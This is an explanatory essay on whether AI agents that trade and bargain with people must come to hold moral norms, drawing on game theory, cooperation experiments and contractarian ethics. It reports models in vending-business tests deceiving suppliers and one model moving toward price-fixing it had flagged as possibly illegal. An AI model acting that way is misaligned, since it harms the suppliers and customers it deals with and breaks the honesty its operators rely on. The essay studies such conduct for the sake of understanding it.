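# Must artificial agents that interact socially with humans come to have moral norms?

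## What the question asks

Artificial agents are software systems or robots that pursue goals and choose actions with some independence from the people who operate them. Some now buy from, sell to and negotiate with people. The question is whether such dealings would give an agent moral norms. This is a new form of an old philosophical problem about how morality relates to self-interest and to reason. Some philosophers think that life among others pushes any agent toward morality through repeated dealings, bargaining, upbringing, punishment or reflection. Others reply that an agent could reason perfectly well, and even keep every rule, without caring about morality.

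### A purchasing agent and its suppliers

Suppose a café uses an artificial agent to do its purchasing. Every morning the agent orders milk, bread and coffee from the same few human suppliers, negotiates prices and settles the invoices. After a year the suppliers like dealing with it because it pays on time and has never misstated an order. Has it acquired a moral norm against cheating them, or only a profitable habit?

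Cases close to this one already exist. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, signed a lease on a Stockholm café and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full operating authority, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Earlier, the company had placed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms. Agents there chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and took customers' requests over a chat service, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

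A year of good conduct settles very little, since an agent with a moral norm and one with a merely profitable habit could both have produced it. Cases where honesty no longer benefits the agent are better evidence. Suppose the baker is retiring on Friday and her last invoice leaves out 400 euros' worth of bread. No future order depends on her, and no other supplier will hear of it. An agent with a moral norm points out the mistake, while one with a merely profitable habit keeps the money. But a crude enough habit would also lead to payment, because the agent would fail to register that anything had changed. The two can be distinguished if the baker writes that she noticed the omission and wants the café to have the bread as a farewell gift. A norm that responds to her claims now permits the agent to keep the money, whereas a blind routine still leads it to pay her.

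### Three readings of "must"

"Must" could refer to rational necessity, meaning that correct reasoning commits any agent to moral norms, whatever goals it started with. Accepting the premises of a valid argument commits a person to the conclusion in much the same way. A coherent description of an agent that makes no reasoning errors and still has no moral commitments would refute this claim, even if nobody ever built the agent. Pointing to an agent that cheats the baker is not enough, because a defender can answer that the agent reasoned badly.

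The word can also state a causal law: social life of a certain kind always produces moral norms in the agents that take part. Here everything hangs on the conditions, and a defender has to list them in advance. How long do the dealings last? Can partners remember a cheat and walk away? What can the agent learn, and how equal are the parties? Given the list, one actual agent that meets every condition and ends up without moral norms is enough to sink the claim. (If the defender adds a fresh condition after each failure, the claim has no content left.)

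"Must" could also be an exaggeration of the claim that social life makes moral norms much more likely. A single social agent without moral norms would not refute that claim. Testing it requires comparing how often moral norms develop in agents that live among others and in similar agents that do not. If the rates are about the same, the claim is false.

None of these readings implies the others. Reason might commit every agent to morality even though most agents fall short. Or every agent raised in a society might pick up moral norms that reason alone does not require.

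Engineers use "must" in yet another way, to express a demand on designers. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, argue that no human community can exist without norms, that communities of humans and machines will not succeed without them either, and that robots entering human society must therefore conform to norms. The demand is sensible, but a community can need norms without its members coming to have them. Malle and colleagues remark that many past communities died out with poor systems of norms.

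Recent tests are more relevant to some of the three readings than to others. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a simulated year, negotiates with suppliers and is scored on its final account balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs for each of three new models, which started with 500 dollars and instructions to make as much money as they could. None colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

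These results don't bear on the claim of rational necessity. They count against the causal claim only if a simulated year with simulated suppliers meets that claim's conditions, which a defender could reasonably doubt. Three models given the same instruction to make a profit are also a small and lopsided sample for judging a tendency. Even if the models had behaved well, their norms might have come from the human writing they were trained on rather than from their interactions with anyone.

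### Moral norms, conventions and prudence

A moral norm is a rule that gives weight to other people's interests or claims and that those who hold it treat as binding even when breaking it would benefit them. A convention is a pattern of behavior that each party follows because the others do, whatever its moral content. A rule of prudence is one that an agent follows because it serves the agent's own goals.

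At the café, all the suppliers deliver to the back door before seven. That is a convention, and if everyone moved to eight o'clock, nobody would have reason to complain. Paying within ten days to earn a discount is prudence. A norm against exploiting the baker's invoicing mistake would be a moral one, if the agent had it. We can't tell which kind a rule is from its wording alone. "Pay on time" could be any of the three, depending on why the agent keeps following it. A convention can also become morally important once other people rely on it for their safety or their living.

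Malle and colleagues define norms in general, which helps with part of this. In their definition, a norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that other members follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone.

The definition covers both social and moral norms, so it doesn't distinguish the café's agent from one that has merely learned what the locals insist on. It also ties norms to what a community already does, so a lone objector to slavery in a slaveholding society would have no norm in this sense, even though she is clearly guided by a moral rule.

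Norms are hard to detect from outside, even with a good definition. An anonymised draft of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a beach in summer, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the standing in line is guided by a norm. Uniformity is one clue, since people queue in an orderly way but eat ice cream in all sorts of ways. Prohibitions are even harder to detect, because someone who complies with one typically does nothing that an observer could see. The café's suppliers have seen a year without fraud, but this could be because no good opportunity for it arose.

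### Compliance and moral motivation

Compliance means acting as a norm requires, whatever the reason. (Malle and colleagues use "norm compliance" more narrowly, for an agent that follows a norm because others follow and demand it.) Moral motivation means being moved by the moral consideration itself, here the baker's claim to her money, and not only by reward or fear of a sanction.

An old puzzle about why anyone should be moral shows the difference between the two. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, presents it as a dilemma. An answer that appeals to morality ("because it would be wrong not to") is circular. An answer that appeals to something plainly unconnected with morality, such as the claim that honesty makes people rich, gives the wrong kind of reason and works more like a bribe. Scanlon credits Socrates with an answer of the right form, that injustice requires a disordered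 soul and that the health of the soul matters more than anything else, though he does not find it very convincing. The dilemma is awkward for anyone who hopes to show that social life leads agents to morality because morality is to their advantage. If an agent keeps its word only because doing so benefits it, the argument has explained its compliance, but a moral motive would have to come from something else.

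Theories that treat morality as a kind of agreement divide in the same way. They all suppose that people want to justify themselves to others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, but they differ on why. Contractarians, who follow Hobbes and build morality from mutual self-interest, think the reason is strategic, because justification helps people get others to do what serves their own interests. Contractualists, who start from the equal moral status of persons, think a moral agent wants to be able to justify its conduct as an end in itself.

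Knowing a norm does not supply the motive to follow it either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a run in which the model Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and later moved toward similar coordination anyway. Across all its runs, it also broke 11 price truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for another model, Kimi. The broken truces are hard to read as a moral failing, because a truce between price-fixers is itself a scheme against customers. The antitrust episode is a clearer example, since the model moved toward conduct it had already identified as possibly illegal.

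A prudent agent and a moral one send the baker the same sum as long as honesty is in their interest. The difference shows once the supplier is leaving, the auditor has gone home, or the agent has become so much better at hiding things that nobody could catch it. An agent that complies out of prudence can be trusted only while its incentives favor compliance, so people would have to keep checking those incentives for as long as they dealt with it.

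### Four possibilities for a superintelligent machine

Philosophers disagree about where a moral motive could come from. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) says that David Hume and Immanuel Kant dominate the debate about beliefs and values. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse adds two possibilities when he asks how a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, would behave toward people.

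If Hume is right that reason fixes no values, the machine could have almost any goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. It might instead be a model of ethical conduct if Kant is right that morality follows from rationality. Thomas Hobbes offers a third possibility, in which beings that fear one another submit to a shared authority for protection. Of the four possibilities, only this one depends mainly on the presence of others. Risse thinks it might hold among several superintelligences that are not closely linked, but he finds it unclear whether humans would gain anything from their arrangement.

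The fourth comes from T. M. Scanlon, the contractualist who posed the dilemma about bribes. It begins with a view about value in general. *Contractualism* (Kumar 2005) illustrates this view with Leonardo's *The Last Supper*. To see the painting as valuable is to see reasons for treating it in certain ways. Some of these reasons are optional, such as reasons to travel to look at it or to read about its restoration. Others hold for everyone, so even someone unmoved by the painting has reason not to attack it with spray paint.

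On this view, human life has value too, because people can assess reasons and govern their lives by them. Everyone capable of judging value therefore has a reason to take other people's interests into account, and anyone who ignores that reason makes a rational mistake. For Scanlon, respecting such beings means treating them only in ways allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. People who do this stand in a relation of mutual recognition. Kumar explains that morally motivated people value this relation itself, which is why wronging a person seems worse than filming a rock video in the Sistine Chapel.

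Risse borrows mainly the first half of this. He suggests that a superintelligence might be moral in the sense of responding fittingly to what it finds, and that the human brain has astonishing abilities that arguably deserve respect. But he notes that animals have astonishing capacities too, and that these have not normally led humans to treat them with respect. People have too often used nature as a mere instrument. He hopes a superintelligence would do better, and concludes that nobody can know whether it would, but that there is no need for pessimism.

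How much the comparison matters depends on how "must" is read. It does not show that Scanlon is wrong about reasons. In a passage Derek Parfit quotes, Scanlon says that people have reason to prevent and relieve the pain of animals and that failing to respond is a moral fault, so he can describe the human record as one long mistake. As a prediction, though, the fourth possibility looks weak. Humans are the best judges of value known so far, and they have often failed to respond to value in plain sight. A defender could object that most animals do not weigh reasons, so how humans treat them does not show how one reasoning being treats another. But slaveholders dealt every day with people who reasoned as well as they did. To respond fittingly, a machine would have to recognise what is valuable about humans and be disposed to act on that, and intelligence by itself may guarantee neither.

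In a later commentary, Risse says that leading philosophers hold every major position in such foundational disputes and that none of these positions has been decisively refuted. He calls this a structural stalemate. If he is right, nobody designing or dealing with an artificial agent can simply assume that one of the four is true.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Arguments about whether cooperation benefits an agent use some basic game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of choices. Utility is a number that represents how a player ranks outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. Utility need not measure pleasure or selfish gain. If an agent cared about the baker, its utilities would reflect that.

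In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. Let cooperating mean honouring a deal and defecting mean cheating on it. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives the usual figures, here with the agent's payoff first and the supplier's second:

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
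| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* names the four payoffs temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0). If the supplier cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the supplier defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The agent does better by defecting in both cases. The supplier faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

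Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. A player that switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. The game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in early 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists. Only the order of the payoffs matters in a single round, but the sizes of the gaps between them also matter once players add up or average payoffs over many rounds.

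The figures also illustrate how compliance differs from moral motivation. Suppose they are sums of money and an inspector fines every cheat 3. Defecting now yields 2 against a cooperator and minus 2 against a defector, so cooperating, which yields 3 and 0, is better in both cases. Now suppose instead that there is no inspector, but the agent counts the supplier's gains as fully as its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 6 and defecting 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. Any weight above two thirds on the supplier's gains also makes cooperating better in both cases. Both agents cooperate, but the agent that faced fines would go back to cheating if the inspector were removed, while the agent that values the supplier's gains would still cooperate.

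All of this concerns a single exchange between parties who may never meet again. But the café's agent deals with the same baker every morning, so how she acts can depend on what the agent did the day before.

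## Repeated dealings and reciprocity

If the agent cheats the baker on Monday, she can refuse to deliver on Tuesday. That threat gives even a purely selfish agent a reason to pay. The reason is stronger when they are more likely to deal again and when the agent cares more about later payoffs.

### When honesty pays a selfish agent

Suppose the baker is as unforgiving as possible. She cooperates until the agent cheats once, and then defects in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

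To decide whether to cheat her, the agent has to weigh payoffs now against payoffs later. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.8, a payoff one round away counts for 0.8 of the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away counts for 0.64. If the agent is perfectly patient but unsure whether there will be another round, δ is the probability that there will be.

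Let T, R and P be the payoffs for temptation (5), reward (3) and punishment (1). An agent that always cooperates gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats today gets T once and P from then on, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent has a 0.8 chance of meeting the baker again after each round, it gets 3/0.2 = 15 by cooperating and 5 + 0.8/0.2 = 9 by cheating, so it pays her. If the chance is only 0.4, it gets 3/0.6 = 5 by cooperating and 5 + 0.4/0.6 ≈ 5.67 by cheating, so it cheats. Cheating gains the agent 2 once and loses it 2 in every later round. The agent can expect an average of four later rounds when the chance is 0.8, but only two thirds of a round when it is 0.4.

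An agent's discount factor is the chance of another round multiplied by how much the agent values the next round's profit relative to this round's. If those are 0.8 and 0.6, the discount factor is 0.48, which is just below the threshold. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 in a laboratory experiment, which put the threshold at 7/20, or 0.35.

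The baker's interests don't enter into this calculation. An agent could pay her at 0.8 the day before she mentions that she may sell the bakery and cheat her at 0.4 the day after, without any change in its goals.

### Reciprocal altruism and tit for tat

The biologist Robert Trivers applied similar reasoning to evolution in 1971. He argued that natural selection can favor helping an unrelated animal, even though the helper loses something at the time, if the recipient is likely to return the help later and gains more from it than the helper loses. He called this reciprocal altruism. If the helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 4, two animals that help each other once each end up 3 ahead. For this to work, the animals have to meet often and be able to recognize and stop helping those that take without giving back.

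Trivers also suggested that gratitude, guilt, friendship and anger at cheats evolved in humans partly to regulate these exchanges. This goes further than the threshold does. A grateful person doesn't calculate, and may return a favor to someone she will never see again. If Trivers is right, reciprocity helps explain why humans have motives that work even when no return is coming, and not only why they comply. But the explanation relies on many generations of selection acting on creatures with emotions. An agent that can work out the threshold afresh every morning has no obvious need for guilt. (Peter Singer later used reciprocal altruism in his account of how moral concern widens.)

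Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested which strategies do well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs and had each program play every other for 200 rounds. The simplest of the 14 entries, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore the partner it is playing, because it never defects first, but it won on total points because so many of its pairings settled into mutual cooperation.

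Tit for tat forgives a cheat who returns to cooperating, and an agent can exploit this. It can cheat a tit-for-tat baker on Monday, cooperate on Tuesday while she retaliates, and start again on Wednesday, getting 5 and 0 in turn. That beats steady cooperation unless the discount factor is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds here, where S is the sucker's payoff of 0. So an agent with a discount factor of 0.6 would deal honestly with an unforgiving baker and cheat a forgiving one every other day.

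Grim trigger has the opposite weakness, because it ends cooperation for good after one late payment, even if a bank error caused the delay. Tit for tat also handles errors badly, since two players using it will keep retaliating against each other after a single mistake. No strategy is best against every set of partners, and Axelrod's winner might have done poorly in a field of programs that always defect.

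### Reputation among strangers

So far the baker has punished only what the agent did to her. Under indirect reciprocity, people help or refuse to help someone because of how that person has treated others. This extends the argument to partners who meet only once, provided that they can learn how each other has behaved.

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published a rule for how likely people must be to know each other's records for helping to do better than refusing. Suppose the helper loses c and the recipient gains b, and suppose people help any stranger they don't know to be a refuser. Let q be the chance that a stranger knows someone's record. A person who always helps loses c and gains b each round. A person who never helps loses nothing and still gets help from those who don't know the record, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping does better when b − c is greater than (1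 − q)b, so q must exceed c/b.

Suppose a delivery for another café arrives at the agent's door by mistake. Redirecting it costs the agent 2 euros of staff time and saves the other café 10, so a selfish agent gains from helping only if q, the share of businesses that know its record, exceeds 0.2. If three businesses in ten know the record, an agent that always helps nets 8 euros a round and one that never helps nets 7. If only one in ten knows it, the figures are 8 and 9, so a selfish agent stops helping.

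The rule assumes that records are accurate and that people read them correctly. Someone who sees the agent turn away a supplier can't tell whether the agent is mean or is refusing to deal with a known cheat, unless they also know the supplier's record. A reputation system that counts every refusal against the refuser therefore punishes those who enforce the rule.

### Repetition also supports unfair terms

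Grim trigger makes mutual cooperation stable above the threshold, but many other arrangements are stable too. As Anwar and Georgalos point out, mutual defection is an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the baker and the agent each expect the other to cheat every day, neither gains by cooperating.

A group of results called the folk theorem generalizes this. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, repetition can sustain any feasible pattern of average payoffs that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves. In the café's game, a player who always defects is sure of at least 1 a round, so any feasible pattern that gives both players an average above 1 can be stable.

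Some of these divisions are plainly exploitative. Suppose the agent cheats every other day and the baker cooperates every day, so that the agent averages 4 a day and the baker 1.5. If she ever defects, the agent will defect forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baker still does best by continuing to cooperate. On a day when the agent is about to cheat her, her discounted total is about 14.2 if she continues and 10 if she defects. On an honest day, the figures are about 15.8 and 14.

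At the same discount factor, the two could also have settled on honest dealing every day. The theory doesn't determine which arrangement they will reach, because that depends on what each expects of the other. This is a serious gap in any argument that repeated dealings lead to moral norms, since the same incentives can sustain an unfair practice as firmly as a fair one.

In *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society*, Diau (2025) describes how exchanges could turn into norms. Agents first trade favors with particular partners. Their habits then become expectations across the whole population, which guide conduct even when agents foresee no return, and some of these expectations later become institutions such as money. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. In the simulations it outlines, a norm is the overall balance of cooperative and uncooperative dealings in a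 population, which the agents never perceive. This statistical pattern does not include members demanding compliance of one another, which is part of Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm. A population could also come to expect half-honest dealing as easily as honest dealing.

### How artificial agents can break the conditions

Reciprocity depends on people recognising one another, remembering what happened and expecting to meet again. Humans usually meet these conditions without trying, at least in a small town, but artificial agents can fail to meet any of them.

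Memory is the easiest condition to remove. Diau's proposal requires agents to tell partners apart, keep a history of each and adjust to how fairly each has behaved. Suppose the café's owner clears her agent's memory every night. If a supplier overcharges the agent on Monday, the agent trusts the supplier just as much on Tuesday, so the supplier has no selfish reason to be honest. The agent still has a reason to pay as long as the supplier remembers, but if the supplier stops delivering bread because the agent didn't pay, the agent may not know why.

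Copying an agent can change whether reputation deters it from cheating. Suppose two copies each buy from one supplier, with a 0.4 chance of another order. Each copy profits by cheating, because it gains 2 now and can expect to lose only 1.33 later. But suppose the copies work for the same account, and the suppliers share information and cut off both copies if either cheats. If only one copy cheats, the account gains 2 but can expect to lose 2.67, so the cheating is unprofitable. If both cheat on the same day, the account still profits, because it gains 4 for the same expected loss. A copy that considers only its own results will still cheat, and the other copy will be cut off too. Developers could also escape a bad reputation by retiring the copy that suppliers distrust and starting another with a clean record.

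Easy changes of identity have the same effect for a single agent. An agent that can open a new account after every fraud gets 5 a round from trusting partners and escapes punishment. The partners can protect themselves by demanding a deposit from newcomers or trusting them only with small orders at first, but these measures also burden honest newcomers.

Detecting fraud matters as much as identifying the agent. At a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that cheats the unforgiving baker gains 2 but loses 8 in expected later payoffs if she catches it. Cheating therefore benefits the agent when the chance of getting caught is below one in four. An agent that is good at disguising short payments could bring the chance below that level without any change in its goals.

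Cooperation can fail from the start if both sides know when their dealings will end. If the owner announces that she will replace the agent on 31 December, a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate on that day. Both sides can foresee this, so cooperating on 30 December can't earn any cooperation on the 31st, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. People often cooperate for a while in such games anyway. The argument assumes that both players are perfectly selfish and that each is certain the other reasons the same way.

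A punishment aimed at an artificial agent may fall on its owner. When the baker stops delivering, the owner has no bread to sell. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Earp and colleagues (2025) ask in what sense an AI system can benefit from an exchange, and how the presence of its developer or deployer changes the transaction. The threshold doesn't require an agent to enjoy anything, but the threat of losing deliveries influences the agent only if its designers have given it goals that make this loss matter.

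### How people treat cooperative machines

An agent has a selfish reason to cooperate only if the people it deals with respond to cooperation. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments, with participants in the United States, that tested whether people respond to cooperation from an AI. All the games were one-shot, so nobody could earn a reputation or had any retaliation to fear. The AI made each choice as often as human players did in the same games.

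In the Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second player, who chose either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. The equal split was chosen by 75% of second players when the first player was human and 34% when it was an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI.

Among second players, 79% had expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% had expected an AI to, so distrust doesn't explain the gap. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either, because people cooperated about equally with humans and AIs in a game where defecting would have lowered their own earnings. In another game, a partner first took a risk to be kind to the participant, who could then share the proceeds or keep everything. 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI, although only 49 and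 51 people, respectively, reached that decision. Those who exploited a kind AI reported less guilt than those who exploited a kind human.

The effect varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American data. The table gives the share of participants who cooperated.

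| | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Neither Japanese difference was statistically significant, though the ten-point gap in the Trust game could reflect a small effect. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. An agent that learned only from how people responded to it might therefore learn different lessons in the two countries.

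One-shot games isolate people's attitudes but leave out the threat that reciprocity depends on. Between March and June 2026, Anwar and Georgalos restored that threat by having 234 people at two British universities each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against other people. Each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, well above the threshold of 0.35. The researchers reset the model between games, so it had no record of how a person had played in earlier ones.

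Without conversation, participants cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds, even though the incentives could have supported full cooperation. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. The model opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games, with or without the chat, so the change came from the people. This fits the folk theorem well, since the payoffs stayed the same and talking changed what people expected of their partner.

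When people chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, although the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. *Algorithm exploitation*, by Karpus and colleagues, cites earlier work on repeated games which found that cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine. Conversation may explain why the results differ.

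Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people were using. In the games with a chat before every round, the most common strategy against another person was tit for tat, at about 40%. Against the model it was unconditional cooperation, also at about 40%, and tit for tat was absent. Unconditional cooperation is safe for people only if the model cooperates too, because a selfish agent does best against someone who always cooperates by defecting in every round. The estimate is uncertain, however, because the model rarely defected first, so few people had a chance to show whether they would retaliate. Those who had threatened to punish a defection followed through only about half the time when one occurred.

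### How language models play

If incentives explained why language models cooperate, the models should cooperate more when another round is likely and less when their partners are strangers or the last round is near. Several experiments bear on this prediction, and most of them count against it.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, all from 2023 or earlier, in games with a known length of ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but when its partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

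This looks like grim trigger, and defecting is the equilibrium choice in a game with a known end. But GPT-4 didn't change its behavior in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. An agent calculating its advantage should have reacted to both. Changes to the prompt also easily swayed it. It started to forgive once the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. When told that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

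Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4. For some of them, the model had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. This raised mutual cooperation slightly in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference to people's scores.

Other studies have found models that cooperate more readily than a selfish player would. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) matched three models with opponents that defected at different rates and found the models more cooperative than humans overall, though their strategies differed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a sharper test, in which open-source models with a memory of earlier rounds played 100 rounds, either with a fixed partner or with partners they knew would change. Reciprocity gives much less reason to cooperate when partners change, and the human players in the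 comparison data then cooperated only 28.5% of the time. Several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

Such figures could reflect something like a norm of decency toward strangers, but they could equally reflect a habit of picking the option that sounds nice, or a failure to notice that the partner had changed. Cooperation rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The wording of the instructions also matters. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which entered models in a tournament against classical strategies and repeated each pairing 20 times, warns that a prompt praising defection would heavily bias the results.

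GPT-5.2 behaved more like a textbook reciprocator in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. Tit for tat was the single strategy that best described its play in every condition. It rarely defected first, and it punished defections for longer than people did. But the chance of another round was always 0.8, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have behaved differently at 0.2.

Simple learning programs respond more to the incentives. Anwar and Georgalos describe work by Kasberger and colleagues on Q-learning algorithms, which start with no strategy and learn by trial and error which choices bring the most reward. How much they cooperated depended on the chance of another round and the reward for cooperating, the same factors that govern human cooperation. In an earlier version of that study, two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to either factor.

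The Q-learning result is the clearest evidence that repeated dealings can produce cooperation in an artificial agent, because these programs had no human writing to imitate. It also shows that cooperation can require little more than learning which choices bring rewards. When cooperation became riskier, the programs cooperated less than people did.

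## Agreement and bargaining between rational agents

If the baker is retiring and leaves some bread off her last invoice, repeated dealings give a selfish agent no reason to pay for it, because she cannot retaliate. On another view, a rational agent would pay her anyway, because agents do better if they are the kind that keep fair agreements. Morality, on this view, consists of the terms that such agents would accept.

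### Hobbes's Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined a Foole who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants (agreements to do something later) and that breaking one may count as injustice. He asks only whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the gain is so large that he no longer needs to fear other people's power.

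Hobbes's answer is mainly political. In *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks edition), he holds that covenants become valid only once a civil power is strong enough to make people keep them. He also replies that someone who openly reasons like the Foole could join a peaceful society only if its members misjudged him, and that such a person could not count on their mistake.

The second reply doesn't need a sovereign, and the philosopher David Gauthier built a theory on a similar idea. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) describes Gauthier's aim as giving the Foole a moral answer instead of a political one. People would keep their agreements because they had reasoned that they should, whether or not anyone could force them to.

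### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier defends morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests. He starts with agents that may want anything and may care nothing for one another. For them, being rational means getting as much as possible of whatever they want.

Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, had already refused to assume that greedy people prefer fairness deep down, or to define reason so that it counts everyone's preferences equally. Either move would put morality into the premises of an argument meant to derive it.

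Such agents can easily see the benefit of agreeing to cooperate, but once they have agreed, each would do better by breaking the agreement. To solve this problem, Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff, so it keeps an agreement only when it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. A constrained maximiser does its part in a joint plan on two conditions. The plan must give it roughly a fair share and leave it no worse off than if everyone acted separately. The agent must also expect, given how likely the others are to do their part, to end up better off than if nobody cooperated.

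Mintoff (1993) stresses in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that the second condition compares cooperating with universal non-cooperation, and leaves out what the agent could get by cheating. Suppose the café's agent is 90% sure that a supplier will honour a deal. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating is worth 2.7 on average, cheating 4.6 and mutual cheating 1. A straightforward maximiser compares 2.7 with 4.6 and cheats. A constrained maximiser compares 2.7 with 1 and cooperates. But if the constrained maximiser is only 30% sure of the supplier, it cheats too, because cooperating is then worth 0.9, which is less than 1.

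A constrained maximiser would tell the retiring baker about the missing 400 euros, because she has already delivered the bread and the agent is better off than it would have been without a deal.

An agent that cares only about its own goals can have reason to become a constrained maximiser. Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Constrained maximisers cooperate with one another and refuse to cooperate with straightforward ones, who therefore never get a chance to cheat anyone. If half the population is constrained, a constrained agent averages 2 per encounter (3 when it meets another constrained agent and 1 otherwise), while a straightforward one gets 1 every time.

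The advantage of being constrained depends entirely on others being able to tell that the constraint is real. An agent that only looked constrained would receive the same offers and could then cheat on every agreement it made.

### How rational agents would fix the terms

A constrained maximiser keeps only agreements that are close to fair, so the theory needs a definition of a fair agreement. Suppose sharing a delivery van with the baker would save the café 100 euros a week. The agent can repay her only by lending her storage space. Each euro's worth costs the café a euro, and she can use at most 50 euros' worth.

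The disagreement point is what each party gets without a bargain, which here is a gain of zero for both. The café could gain at most 100 euros and the baker at most 50. Gauthier measures a party's concession as the share of its possible gain that it gives up. If the baker received the full 50, she would concede nothing and the café would concede half. Under his rule, minimax concession, the parties choose the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Here each concedes one third, so the café gains about 67 euros and the baker about 33.

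He defends the rule by arguing that no agreement is possible unless somebody concedes at least this much. All the parties are equally rational, so if conceding this much were irrational for one of them, it would be irrational for all, and there would be no deal. Since a deal benefits everyone, making the concession must be rational. The parties will not concede more than this because agreement does not require it.

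The mathematician John Nash had proposed a different solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. In the van example, it gives each side 50 euros, because 50 × 50 is 2,500, while Gauthier's split gives 67 × 33, or about 2,200. Both rules use the same information, and there is a respectable case for each as a description of what rational bargainers would accept. If the agent follows Gauthier and the baker follows Nash, they demand about 117 euros in total from a saving of 100, and the deal falls through. Rationality does not seem to guarantee that they will use the same rule.

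Gauthier acknowledges that most cooperation involves no actual bargaining. He proposes judging an arrangement by whether the people involved would have agreed to it.

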